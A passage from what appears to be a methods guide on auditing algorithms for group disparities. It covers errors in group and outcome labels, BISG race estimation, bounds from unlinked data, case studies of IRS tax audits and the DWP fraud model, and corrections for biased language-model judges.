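The 10-point gap shrinks to 6.2 points. As in the earlier example with 900 mislabelled applicants, most of the reduction comes from errors in the larger group, because the 180 people from M make up 36% of those recorded as N.

When errors are unrelated to the decision, the shrinkage follows a simple rule:

measured gap = true gap × (share of recorded M who are really M + share of recorded N who are really N − 1)

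Here the measured gap is 10 × (0.977 + 0.64 − 1) = 6.2 points. An auditor can use a validation subsample to apply the rule in reverse and correct a measured gap. Asking 300 randomly chosen eligible people recorded as N which group they belong to would measure the 64% to within about 5 points. Dividing 6.2 by the bracketed term would give a corrected gap of roughly 9 to 11 points, before accounting for sampling error in the measured gap or error in M's share.

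The rule fails if the errors depend on the decision. Suppose that the agency labels M correctly but records 80 of the 400 eligible people in N as M. The result depends on which 80 people they are:

| Who the 80 mislabelled people are | Rate for recorded M | Rate for recorded N | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mix of approved and refused | 79.8% | 70.0% | 9.8 points |
| All approved | 80.4% | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
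| All refused | 78.3% | 87.5% | −9.2 points |

The same number of wrong group labels can leave the measured gap between groups almost unchanged, nearly double it or reverse it. Such distortion could happen if staff correct the labels of people they approve but never recheck those of people they refuse.

### Estimating race from a name and address

When no group labels exist, US regulators and researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census data on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a car loan case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

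Suppose that N makes up 10% of a country's population, and that an applicant has a surname more common in N and lives in a district where many members of N live. BISG then works as follows:

1. Look up the surname. Of the people who have it, 40% belong to N and 60% to M.
2. Look up the district. It is home to 20% of all members of N and 5% of all members of M.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group. This gives 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 for N and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for M.
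4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The applicant's probability of belonging to N is 0.08 / 0.11, or 73%.

The surname alone would give 40%, and the district alone about 31%. Both are well above N's 10% share of the population, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

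Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, report how well BISG separates members of each group from everyone else. They measure the chance that BISG gives a random member of a group a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance is between 0.93 and 0.95 for white, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander people, but only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

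### Assigning people to a group or weighting them

An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. The thresholded method assigns each person to a group if the probability exceeds a cutoff and drops anyone who does not reach it. The applicant above would count as a member of N with a cutoff of 50%, and would drop out with a cutoff of 80%. The weighted method keeps everyone and divides each person between the groups, so the applicant counts as 0.73 of a person in N and 0.27 in M. A group's selection rate is then

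sum of the probabilities of selected people / sum of the probabilities of all people

Chen and colleagues use two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 people each to show how the thresholded method can go wrong. The rich neighbourhood has 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 of a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. Neighbourhood is the only proxy, so a 50% cutoff assigns all the rich residents to the advantaged group and all the poor residents to the disadvantaged one.

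In the first row of the table, a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. In the second, it approves 70% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged residents in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30%, respectively, in the poor one. The third row swaps the two groups' approval rates from the second row within each neighbourhood. The weighted figures are calculated with the formula above.

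| Treatment of neighbours from different groups | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Disadvantaged group 10 points higher | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Disadvantaged group 10 points lower | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The thresholded method exaggerates the gap in every row because it measures the difference between a rich neighbourhood and a poor one. The error in the weighted method comes only from differences between neighbours. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample, the error in a group's weighted rate is

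− average covariance between membership and approval among people with the same proxies / group's share of the population

The weighted method measures the gap correctly if group membership and the decision are unrelated among people with the same proxies, so that their covariance is zero. The covariance is positive if members of a group get approval more often than other people with the same proxies. The method understates the gap if this is true of the advantaged group and overstates it if this is true of the disadvantaged group.

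The thresholded method has more sources of error. With neighbourhood as the proxy, it overstates the gap if all four of these conditions hold and at least one of the differences is not zero:

- In areas assigned to the advantaged group, the disadvantaged residents get approval at least as often as the advantaged ones.
- In areas assigned to the disadvantaged group, the same is true.
- Advantaged people who live outside the areas assigned to their group get approval no more often than those inside.
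- Disadvantaged people who live outside the areas assigned to their group get approval at least as often as those inside.

If all four comparisons are reversed, the method understates the gap. If only some are reversed, the result depends on the size of each difference. With a high cutoff, differences between areas usually matter most, because the method drops many of the people who live in mixed areas.

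Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' self-reported race. Their only proxy was the census tract, a small neighbourhood area. As in the third row of the table, the thresholded method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted method understated them. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

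Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of unclassified people, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cutoff is safer, since it did better here only because opposite errors happened to cancel out. The weighted method is usually the better choice because an auditor can often tell whether it overstates or understates the gap. In lending, for example, evidence that white applicants do better than their neighbours would suggest that the true gap is larger than the weighted estimate.

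The weighted method can give exact selection rates if the proxies include every input the algorithm uses. People with the same proxies then always receive the same decision, so group and decision cannot be related among them. But the auditor would need the probability of belonging to each group for every combination of inputs, which census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods don't provide.

### Error rates with estimated groups

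Chen and colleagues analysed only the average outcome in each group, such as its selection rate. Wastvedt and colleagues extended the analysis to measures that also depend on the true outcome, including false negative and false positive rates. For the false negative rate, the share of eligible people whom the algorithm refuses, the error depends on two unknown quantities:

- ε is the average error in the estimated probabilities among eligible people who were refused.
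- ε′ is the average error among eligible people who were approved.

In the second version of the benefit example, suppose the estimated probability of belonging to N averages 13% among eligible people who were refused and 9% among those who were approved.

| | People | Really in N | Average estimated probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible and refused | 840 | 14.3% | 13% | ε = −1.3 points |
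| Eligible and approved | 3,160 | 8.9% | 9% | ε′ = +0.1 points |

The weighted method counts 109 refused and 284 approved people in N, so it estimates N's false negative rate at 27.7% instead of 30%. The estimated gap between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5. Errors of about a percentage point or less distort the gap this much because N makes up only a tenth of the eligible people.

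Wastvedt and colleagues give a formula for the error in the weighted rate:

error = [(1 − W) × F × ε − W × (1 − F) × ε′] / s

W is the group's weighted false negative rate, F is the rate for everyone, and s is the group's true share of eligible people. With W = 0.277, F = 0.21 and s = 0.10, the error is −2.3 points, which matches the table. If the probabilities overstated N's share by the same proportion in both rows, the two terms would cancel and the rate would be correct.

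The auditor can calculate W and F from the file, and may find s in published statistics. The auditor cannot work out ε or ε′ from the file, so has to try a range of plausible values for them and report the resulting range for the rate.

Wastvedt and colleagues applied this to a reconstruction of SCORE, a tool that helps doctors decide which women to test for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. They used insurance claims from women in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, and tested the model on 100,000 records. The outcome was an osteoporosis diagnosis within six months of a fracture. They estimated race with BISG and a modified BIFSG, and took each group's share of osteoporosis cases from published rates. They dropped two of the six racial and ethnic groups because they could not find accurate rates for them.

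They first assumed errors as large as those found in a separate dataset where people had reported their race, and then relative errors of 5%, 10% and 20% in each group's share. If the errors in race were unrelated to the model's mistakes, some differences in false positive rates remained even at high error levels. If the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated, the ranges for all four groups overlapped at 20%, so one could not tell from the data which group was worse off. With errors as small as those of the modified BIFSG, the correlation made little difference.

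The researchers considered uncorrelated errors more plausible, since they saw no reason why osteoporosis should be related to having an unusual name for one's group or being a minority in one's neighbourhood. This reasoning is less certain for a recorded diagnosis than for the disease itself, because people who live where their group is a minority may have better or worse access to doctors, which affects who gets diagnosed.

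### Bounds from two separate datasets

An auditor who wants to avoid such assumptions can calculate every gap that is consistent with the data. Kallus and colleagues consider two datasets that cannot be linked person by person. One contains decisions and proxies, such as the area where each applicant lives. The other, such as a census, contains proxies and group labels.

Suppose that an algorithm selects 44% of the people in an area where a group makes up 90% of the population. People outside the group can account for at most 10 of the 44 percentage points, so at least 34 must come from the group. At most, all 44 do. The group's selection rate is therefore between

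0.34 / 0.90 = 38% and 0.44 / 0.90 = 49%

If the group makes up only 30% of the area's residents, its selection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The algorithm could have selected none of its members, because the other 70% of residents are enough to account for everyone selected. It could also have selected all of them.

In general, if the algorithm selects a share s of an area's residents and the group makes up a share g of them, the limits are

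lowest rate = max(0, s + g − 1) / g

highest rate = min(s, g) / g

The auditor combines these limits across areas into one range. More data from the same areas cannot narrow this range, because it would remain even if the auditor knew s and g exactly. It narrows only if the areas are more segregated, nearly everyone in an area receives the same decision, or the auditor finds better proxies or makes an extra assumption.

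Kallus and colleagues tried this on 14,903 mortgage applications from white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, using county, income or both as proxies. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and included zero. County was more informative than income, and using both added very little. The ranges were more useful in a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race much better.

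Wide bounds still show that any precise figure from the same data depends on an assumption. For example, BISG with weighting produces a single number by assuming that group and decision are unrelated among people with the same name and address.

### Estimated race in a study of US tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, applied these ideas to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which selects tax returns to audit without knowing taxpayers' race. The researchers had about 148 million returns for 2014 and records of 780,000 audits, and used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

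The bounds of Kallus and colleagues were too wide to show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. Elzayn and colleagues narrowed the range by making stronger assumptions, which they checked on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* reports that the team also tested its predictions of race on voter records from North Carolina, which used to require people to state their race when registering.

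The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity given the overall audit rate of 0.54%.

Even among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. To investigate the cause, the researchers simulated other ways to choose returns, using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. The simulated algorithm selected Black claimants more often than others when it was designed to find overclaimed credits, but less often when it was designed to find the largest total amount of unreported tax.

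Estimated race can therefore support an audit if the gap is large and the auditor can check the assumptions on people whose race is known. An audit with a small gap and no such check would be much less convincing. Gosciak and colleagues, for instance, found that BIFSG made early health estimates for individual groups more accurate on average, but significantly improved the estimated gaps between groups for only three of the six health measures.

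### A welfare audit with only one protected characteristic

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff then decide whether to pay. DWP asks claimants optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, but analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, reports that the response rate among people flagged as high risk was below this threshold.

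Age was therefore the only legally protected characteristic that DWP measured, because it could calculate age from dates of birth. It also compared claimants by nationality, whether they claimed as a couple and whether they had reported an illness. The assessment warns that none of these can stand in for a protected characteristic. A couple who claim together may not be married, for example, and a reported illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability.

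Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal DWP analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that DWP has used nationality, relationship status and reported illness as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. These categories have caused some confusion, so readers of these analyses need to know which question claimants answered.

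DWP concluded in 2025 that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it would keep using the model, but planned to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. The assessment did not measure ethnicity, sex or disability, so the data cannot support such a broad conclusion. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes evidence to Parliament from Amnesty International, which argued that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

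IMA (2026), a review by a UK watchdog for citizens' rights, reports DWP's assurance that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. A gap between groups is still possible because other inputs can be related to nationality. DWP's assessment found that the model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, while staff refused similar shares of the flagged requests from both groups.

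DWP had good reason to worry about a low response rate, but a fixed cutoff treats a file with 69% of the answers like one with none. DWP could have calculated worst-case bounds, as an auditor can for missing outcomes, or asked a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants again. Wrong answers would still be a problem. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so wrong labels may be more common among the people the model flags. Such errors can inflate or reverse a gap.

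### Privacy, dignity and the cost of not measuring

There are serious objections to collecting or inferring group labels. Bogen warns that careless methods can misrepresent people's identities, increase surveillance of groups that already face discrimination, and lead to misuse, including human rights abuses. Gosciak and colleagues add that racial categories are social constructs that may not match how people see themselves, and that inferring race statistically can reinforce those categories.

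Inferring group membership also raises a problem of consent. Someone who leaves a question about ethnicity blank has made a choice, and an auditor who estimates the answer from their surname overrides that choice. The weighted method still creates a sensitive estimate about the person, even though it never assigns them to a single group.

Not measuring disparities also harms people, largely those whom the privacy objections aim to protect. The IRS did not collect race or use it to select returns, yet it audited Black taxpayers at no less than about three times the rate of others. Without estimated race, Elzayn and colleagues could not have measured that gap across the whole tax system. Bogen argues that missing demographic data is neither a good excuse for avoiding an assessment nor a justification for collecting data indiscriminately.

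Several safeguards reduce the risk. A separate team can hold the labels, keep them away from the staff and models that make decisions, and delete them after calculating the rates. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, lets two organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their records. An auditor can also publish only totals and add the privacy noise discussed earlier to them.

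The least intrusive way to get accurate labels is usually to ask a random sample of people, explain the purpose and accept refusals. This involves far fewer people than estimating everyone's race, and it lets the auditor check any estimates for the rest. Asking is especially important for groups such as American Indians and Alaska Natives, for whom BISG is only slightly better than guessing. The auditor has to oversample such small groups, and may need help finding their members from organisations those members trust.

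## Checking the outcome labels for errors

Even if an auditor has every record and every group label, some of the outcome labels may be wrong. Clerks tick the wrong box, investigators read the same evidence differently, and transcribers tidy up what people said. Carefully re-labelling some records can reveal these errors. It does not help when the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing, such as rearrest instead of reoffending.

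### How label errors change a measured rate

For one group, let t be the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of people who are truly eligible. Let α be the share of eligible people recorded as ineligible, and β the share of ineligible people recorded as eligible. We assume for now that approved and refused people with the same true outcome are equally likely to be mislabeled.

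The people listed as eligible then come from two sources. A share π(1 − α) of the group is truly eligible, and the algorithm approves these people at rate t. A share (1 − π)β is not eligible, and the algorithm approves these people at rate f. Dividing the approved people on the list by everyone on it gives

measured true positive rate = [π(1 − α)t + (1 − π)βf] / [π(1 − α) + (1 − π)β]

This is a weighted average of t and f, so the measured rate gets closer to f as the list includes more ineligible people. In every row of the table, the algorithm really approves 80% of eligible people and 20% of ineligible people.

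| Share eligible (π) | Eligible, listed as ineligible (α) | Ineligible, listed as eligible (β) | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 10% | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 71.4% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 50.0% | 20.7% |
| 40% | 10% | 0% | 80.0% | 23.8% |

The first row is the earlier case in which the agency lists 60 of N's 600 ineligible applicants as eligible. The next two rows have the same error rates but differ by more than 21 points, although the algorithm treats both groups alike. In the group where only 10% are eligible, the records of 1,000 people would list 90 of the 100 eligible people and 90 of the 900 ineligible people as eligible, so half of those listed would be ineligible.

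In the last row, the records miss some eligible people but list no ineligible people as eligible, and the true positive rate stays correct. When checking that rate, the errors to look for are therefore people wrongly listed as eligible, especially in groups where few people are eligible.

Label errors can also hide a gap. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other's are wrong. A classifier appears to have a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, but the second group's rate is 67% when measured against the true labels. Auditors should avoid the paper's formula for recovering true rates from measured ones, because it assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the classifier's decisions are unrelated to the true outcome. Applied to the paper's own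 example, the formula gives 42% instead of 67%.

The direction of the distortion is harder to predict when label errors depend on the decision. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that errors in a reference test can make a new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tend to be wrong about the same patients. In the second version of the benefit example, suppose that the officials who record eligibility can see the algorithm's decisions and defer to them. They list as ineligible half of the 120 eligible people in N whom the algorithm refused. N's measured rate becomes 280 / 340, or 82.4%, so N appears slightly better off than M when it is actually 10 points worse off.

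### A speech recognition gap that came from the transcripts

Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found a gap of this kind in an audit of speech recognition. They set out to repeat, in India, a US study in which five commercial systems made far more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. They recorded 112 high school and college students from rural and urban areas, all of whom spoke English as a second language, and tested systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

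The outcome label in such an audit is a human transcript. The auditor compares it with the machine's transcript and calculates the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the machine replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number of words in the human transcript.

Mishra and Gorana hired experienced freelance transcribers with backgrounds similar to those of data labelers for AI companies in India. They scored the three systems against the raw transcripts and then against two corrected versions. In the first correction, their team restored the speakers' wording where transcribers had fixed the grammar, paraphrased or shortened sentences. In the second, they added missing filler words and half-spoken words.

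All three systems appeared to serve rural students much worse than urban ones when scored against the raw transcripts. The difference disappeared after the corrections. The average word error rate fell by about 10%, to close to the industry benchmark of 0.1. The improvement came only from the rural students.

The transcribers, who were urban, had corrected the rural students' grammar against their instructions. Suppose a student says "he go to market" and the machine transcribes this correctly. If the transcriber writes "he goes to the market", the machine appears to have replaced one word and left out another, for an error rate of 2/5, or 40%. The transcriber's corrections would not have created this false error for students who spoke in more standard grammar.

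The explanation is convincing, but the measurements are limited. The rural-urban gap appears only in a chart, without figures or margins of error, and the paper does not state how many of the students were rural. With only 112 students, a modest real gap could remain after the corrections. The researchers' own team also made the corrections, and the paper does not report whether they had seen the machine transcripts or knew which students were rural. Corrections by an independent group without that information would have provided stronger evidence.

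### Flipping labels at random

Adebayo and colleagues ran much larger but less realistic label-flipping experiments. They treated the original labels as correct, flipped some at random, and compared the calibration error of the largest and smallest group in each of six tasks before and after the flips. To calculate this error, they sorted predictions into ten confidence bands, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of predictions that were correct, and averaged the differences.

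Adebayo and colleagues call the larger percentage change in the smallest groups expected, because flipping even a few labels in a small group can have a dramatic effect on its accuracy. But flipping 10% of the labels at random changes about 10% of them in every group, whatever its size. If a model is wrong about a share e of a group and the researchers flip a share q of the labels, the measured error rate is on average

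e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

With e = 20% and q = 10%, that is 26%, whether the group has 100 people or 100,000. Group size affects only the scatter around this average. In the group of 100, the result would usually fall between 20% and 32%, while in the group of 100,000 it would be almost exactly 26%.

Other differences between groups could explain the pattern. Random label flips lower measured accuracy more for confident predictions. If a model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers its measured accuracy on those predictions to 82%. If it is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence, the same flips lower measured accuracy only to 58%. The same rise in calibration error is also a larger percentage change in a group whose error was small to begin with. Two of the five datasets had more than 400,000 records each and were used to compare only the sexes,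 so even the smaller group was probably large.

The experiments show that equal rates of label error can distort one group's figures more than another's, but they do not show that a group's small size makes it more vulnerable. They measured each group's calibration error, not the gap between groups. They also did not cover errors that are more common in one group, like those in the Indian transcripts.

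### Re-labelling a validation subsample

To find out how wrong the labels are, an auditor needs better labels for some of the records. A workable procedure is:

1. Write down what counts as a positive outcome, including how to treat unclear cases.
2. Have two people label the same random batch of records separately, and compare how often they agree in each group.
3. Draw a validation subsample at random from every combination of group and decision. In the benefit example, these are approved and refused applicants in M and in N.
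4. Have careful labellers re-label the subsample without seeing the old label, the algorithm's decision or, where possible, the person's group.
5. Compare old and new labels in each combination.

Agreement between labellers can vary widely from one language to another. In *CulturalRiddles (2026)*, which tests language models on riddles from many cultures, native speakers scored the answers. Their agreement ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

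Comparing kappa between groups can be misleading when the outcome is more common in one group than the other. Suppose two investigators agree on 90% of cases in both groups. If each finds 40% of the applicants in one group eligible, they would agree on 52% of cases by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79. If each finds only 10% eligible in the other group, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. An auditor should also report the percentage of cases on which the labellers agree.

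Labellers can agree closely and still be wrong, for example when two urban transcribers both fix a rural student's grammar. The blind re-labellers therefore need to know the group well and have better evidence than the original labellers had, such as the full case file or a clearer recording.

Software can help identify which labels to check first. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes a check that flags suspicious labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. In a test on celebrity photographs, the researchers corrupted one group's labels at two levels of severity. The share of that group's labels that were flagged rose from 3.1% to 9.3% at the lower level and 15.0% at the higher one, while the other group's share stayed near 3%. The paper cautions that these figures indicate possible errors but do not estimate how common errors are. The check is also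 less sensitive when the model has learned the same systematic errors.

### Why re-checking only the apparent mistakes misleads

An organisation that disputes an audit may offer to re-check only the cases where the algorithm and the records disagree. This favours the algorithm, although it seems efficient to check the cases where something appears to have gone wrong.

In the second version of the benefit example, the true rates are 80% for M and 70% for N. Suppose M's labels are correct but N's are wrong 10% of the time in both directions.

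| Labels used for N | N's true positive rate | Gap between M and N |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 62.9% | 17.1 points |
| Apparent mistakes re-checked | 73.0% | 7.0 points |
| Everyone re-labelled | 70.0% | 10.0 points |

The re-check covers 156 refused people listed as eligible and 136 approved people listed as ineligible. It correctly removes 48 people from the eligible list and adds 28. But it misses 12 approved people wrongly listed as eligible and 12 refused people wrongly listed as ineligible. Nobody checks these 24 records because they agree with the algorithm's decisions, and each error makes the algorithm look better.

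Re-checking only the disagreements can make even random decisions look informative. If the agency approved half of N at random, the true and false positive rates would both be 50%. With the same label errors, re-checking the disagreements would give estimates of 56% and 46%.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. They used it to compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one, applying a third test only where the two disagreed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, reports that researchers typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives special attention to its problems.

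Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommended also testing at least some of the cases where the two tests agree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are unsure whether the modified methods that do this remove enough of the error. An auditor can avoid this error by selecting cases at random with known probabilities and weighting each one by the inverse of its selection probability. The auditor can still re-label a larger share of the disagreements, as long as every kind of case has some chance of selection.

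### Correcting the measured rate

Once the auditor knows the error rates, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the notation above,

number truly eligible = (number listed as eligible − β × everyone) / (1 − α − β)

An auditor can apply this to a group's approved members and then to the whole group. Dividing the first result by the second cancels the denominator and leaves

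corrected true positive rate = (approved and listed as eligible − β × approved) / (listed as eligible − β × everyone)

In the example with 10% label errors, the records list 420 members of N as eligible, and the algorithm approved 264 of them. It approved 400 of N's 1,000 members in total, so the corrected rate is (264 − 40) / (420 − 100) = 70%.

The correction makes the result less certain, because the auditor has to estimate β. A random validation subsample of 300 people from N would include about 180 who are truly ineligible, enough to measure β to within about 4 points. The corrected rate is 66.7% if β is 6% and 74.3% if β is 14%. The uncorrected 62.9% was 7 points too low, even though it looked exact because it came from the agency's whole file.

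The correction is unreliable when few people are eligible. If only 10% of a group of 1,000 were eligible, the same range for β would give corrected rates from 62% to an impossible 134%. The correction also gives the wrong answer when label errors depend on the algorithm's decision. If the algorithm had refused all 60 of the ineligible people listed as eligible in N, the formula would give 66.3% instead of 70%.

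A subsample drawn separately from approved and refused applicants avoids that assumption. Suppose the auditor re-labels 150 of the 400 approved members of N and finds 105 eligible, then re-labels 150 of the 600 refused members and finds 30 eligible. Scaling up gives 280 eligible people among the approved and 120 among the refused, so an estimated 70% of eligible people were approved, with a margin of about 6 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the refused applicants, so re-labelling 100 approved and 200 refused people instead would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

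*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels (2026)* notes that using only the re-labelled records is valid if the researcher knows each record's chance of selection, but it ignores the information in the old labels. In the benefit example, the auditor can use some of that information by splitting both the approved and the refused applicants by old label and scaling up each group separately. With 150 people from each decision, this reduces the margin from about 6 points to about 4. That is about as precise as the correction formula, and it doesn't require errors to be unrelated to the decision, so the formula is most useful when the error rates come from another source, such as an earlier study of the same records.

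### Using records that nobody has labelled

Sometimes only the validation subsample has outcome labels. Labelling is slow in medicine, where Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, put the time at up to 10 minutes for a hospital discharge summary. Their method, Infairness, uses the unlabelled records to make a small labelled sample go further:

1. Experts label a random sample of records.
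2. For each group, the auditor fits a model that predicts the true outcome from the audited algorithm's score and decision and from other recorded facts.
3. The model gives every unlabelled record a probability of being positive.
4. The auditor calculates each group's rates from these probabilities, so a record with a probability of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a positive.

Even if the prediction model is wrong, the estimated gap converges on the true one as long as the model includes the algorithm's score and decision, because its errors then average out within each group.

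Gao and Gronsbell used Infairness to audit software that detects depression from discharge summaries. They had expert labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, compared with using only the labelled patients. Neither gap was statistically significant.

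An older method assumes that the scores follow a particular mathematical shape. When that assumption was false in the researchers' simulations, the method substantially underestimated the gap, and only about 70% of its 95% intervals contained the true gap. Increasing the number of labels from 400 to 1,000 lowered that share to below 40%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Infairness requires random labelling, although the auditor may sample each group at a different rate. If the chance of being labelled also depends on the decision, the auditor has to add weights. In a test with only about 40 labelled people in the smallest group, the intervals from Infairness and the other methods contained the true value less often than they should have.

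### Language models as labellers

Language models now often do the labelling. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and typically use it to mark another system's answers as right or wrong. A judge can label a million answers cheaply, but its errors distort the measured gap between groups just as a clerk's errors do.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of M's questions correctly and 70% of N's, and a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same judge error rates in an example. The judge will mark 78% of M's answers and 72% of N's as correct, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6. If the judge recognises only half of the wrong answers in N's language, it will mark 78% of N's answers as correct too, and the gap will disappear.

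#### Judge errors that differ by group

Such differences are realistic. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages (2026)*, a survey of 33 papers, warns that LLM judges often overestimate performance in languages with little training data. In *To Lie or Not to Lie? (2026)*, judges decided whether a model had agreed to write misinformation. They matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but markedly less often in Igbo.

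Dialect can also affect labels within one language. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation (2026)* found that all 19 models tested labelled text in Standard American English differently from text in African American Vernacular English. *JuICE (2026)*, a benchmark of cultural mistakes, found that judges detect surface errors more readily than errors that require local knowledge to recognise.

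Other results are more reassuring. Judges in *CulturalRiddles* agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks (2026)* compared a model's labels with those of individual people on three datasets. The model's error rate did not depend on the person's demographic group on two datasets, but on the third it disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with evaluators from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. Because the pattern varies so much between tasks, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge (2026)* recommends validating judges separately for each language, and the same reasoning supports validating them separately for each group in an audit.

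Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement (2026)* had juries of similar judges vote on two benchmarks. Estimates of a jury's accuracy that treated the judges' errors as independent were typically off by 8 to 9 points, while estimates that allowed for shared errors were off by less than 1. The paper also found that irrelevant features, such as the order of the answers, still affected stronger judges, though less than weaker ones.

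#### Correcting a judge with human labels

Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to judges, estimating a judge's error rates from a set of answers that both the judge and people have marked. Their interval includes the uncertainty in these error rates, which does not shrink when the judge alone marks more answers. The formula stays valid if this set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the audit data, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

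Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts from the human labels:

estimate = human average in the subsample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average in the subsample)

If λ = 1, people mark 72% of N's subsample as correct, and the judge marks 68% of the subsample and 65% of all N's answers as correct, then the estimate is 72 + (65 − 68) = 69%. The PPI++ version sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight.

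With a judge as weak as the one above, the choice of method affects the margin of error. If people mark 200 randomly chosen answers from N and the judge marks a practically unlimited number, the margin is about 8 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction, about 6 with the 200 human labels alone, and about 5 with PPI++.

Measuring the judge's errors once and applying the same correction to both sides of a comparison saves money, but it can distort the comparison if the judge is less accurate on one side. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shared correction on two language models, and the arithmetic is the same for two groups of people. On a set of biology questions, one model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the other's, and the judge was much worse at marking the more accurate model's answers.

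| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One shared Rogan–Gladen correction | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

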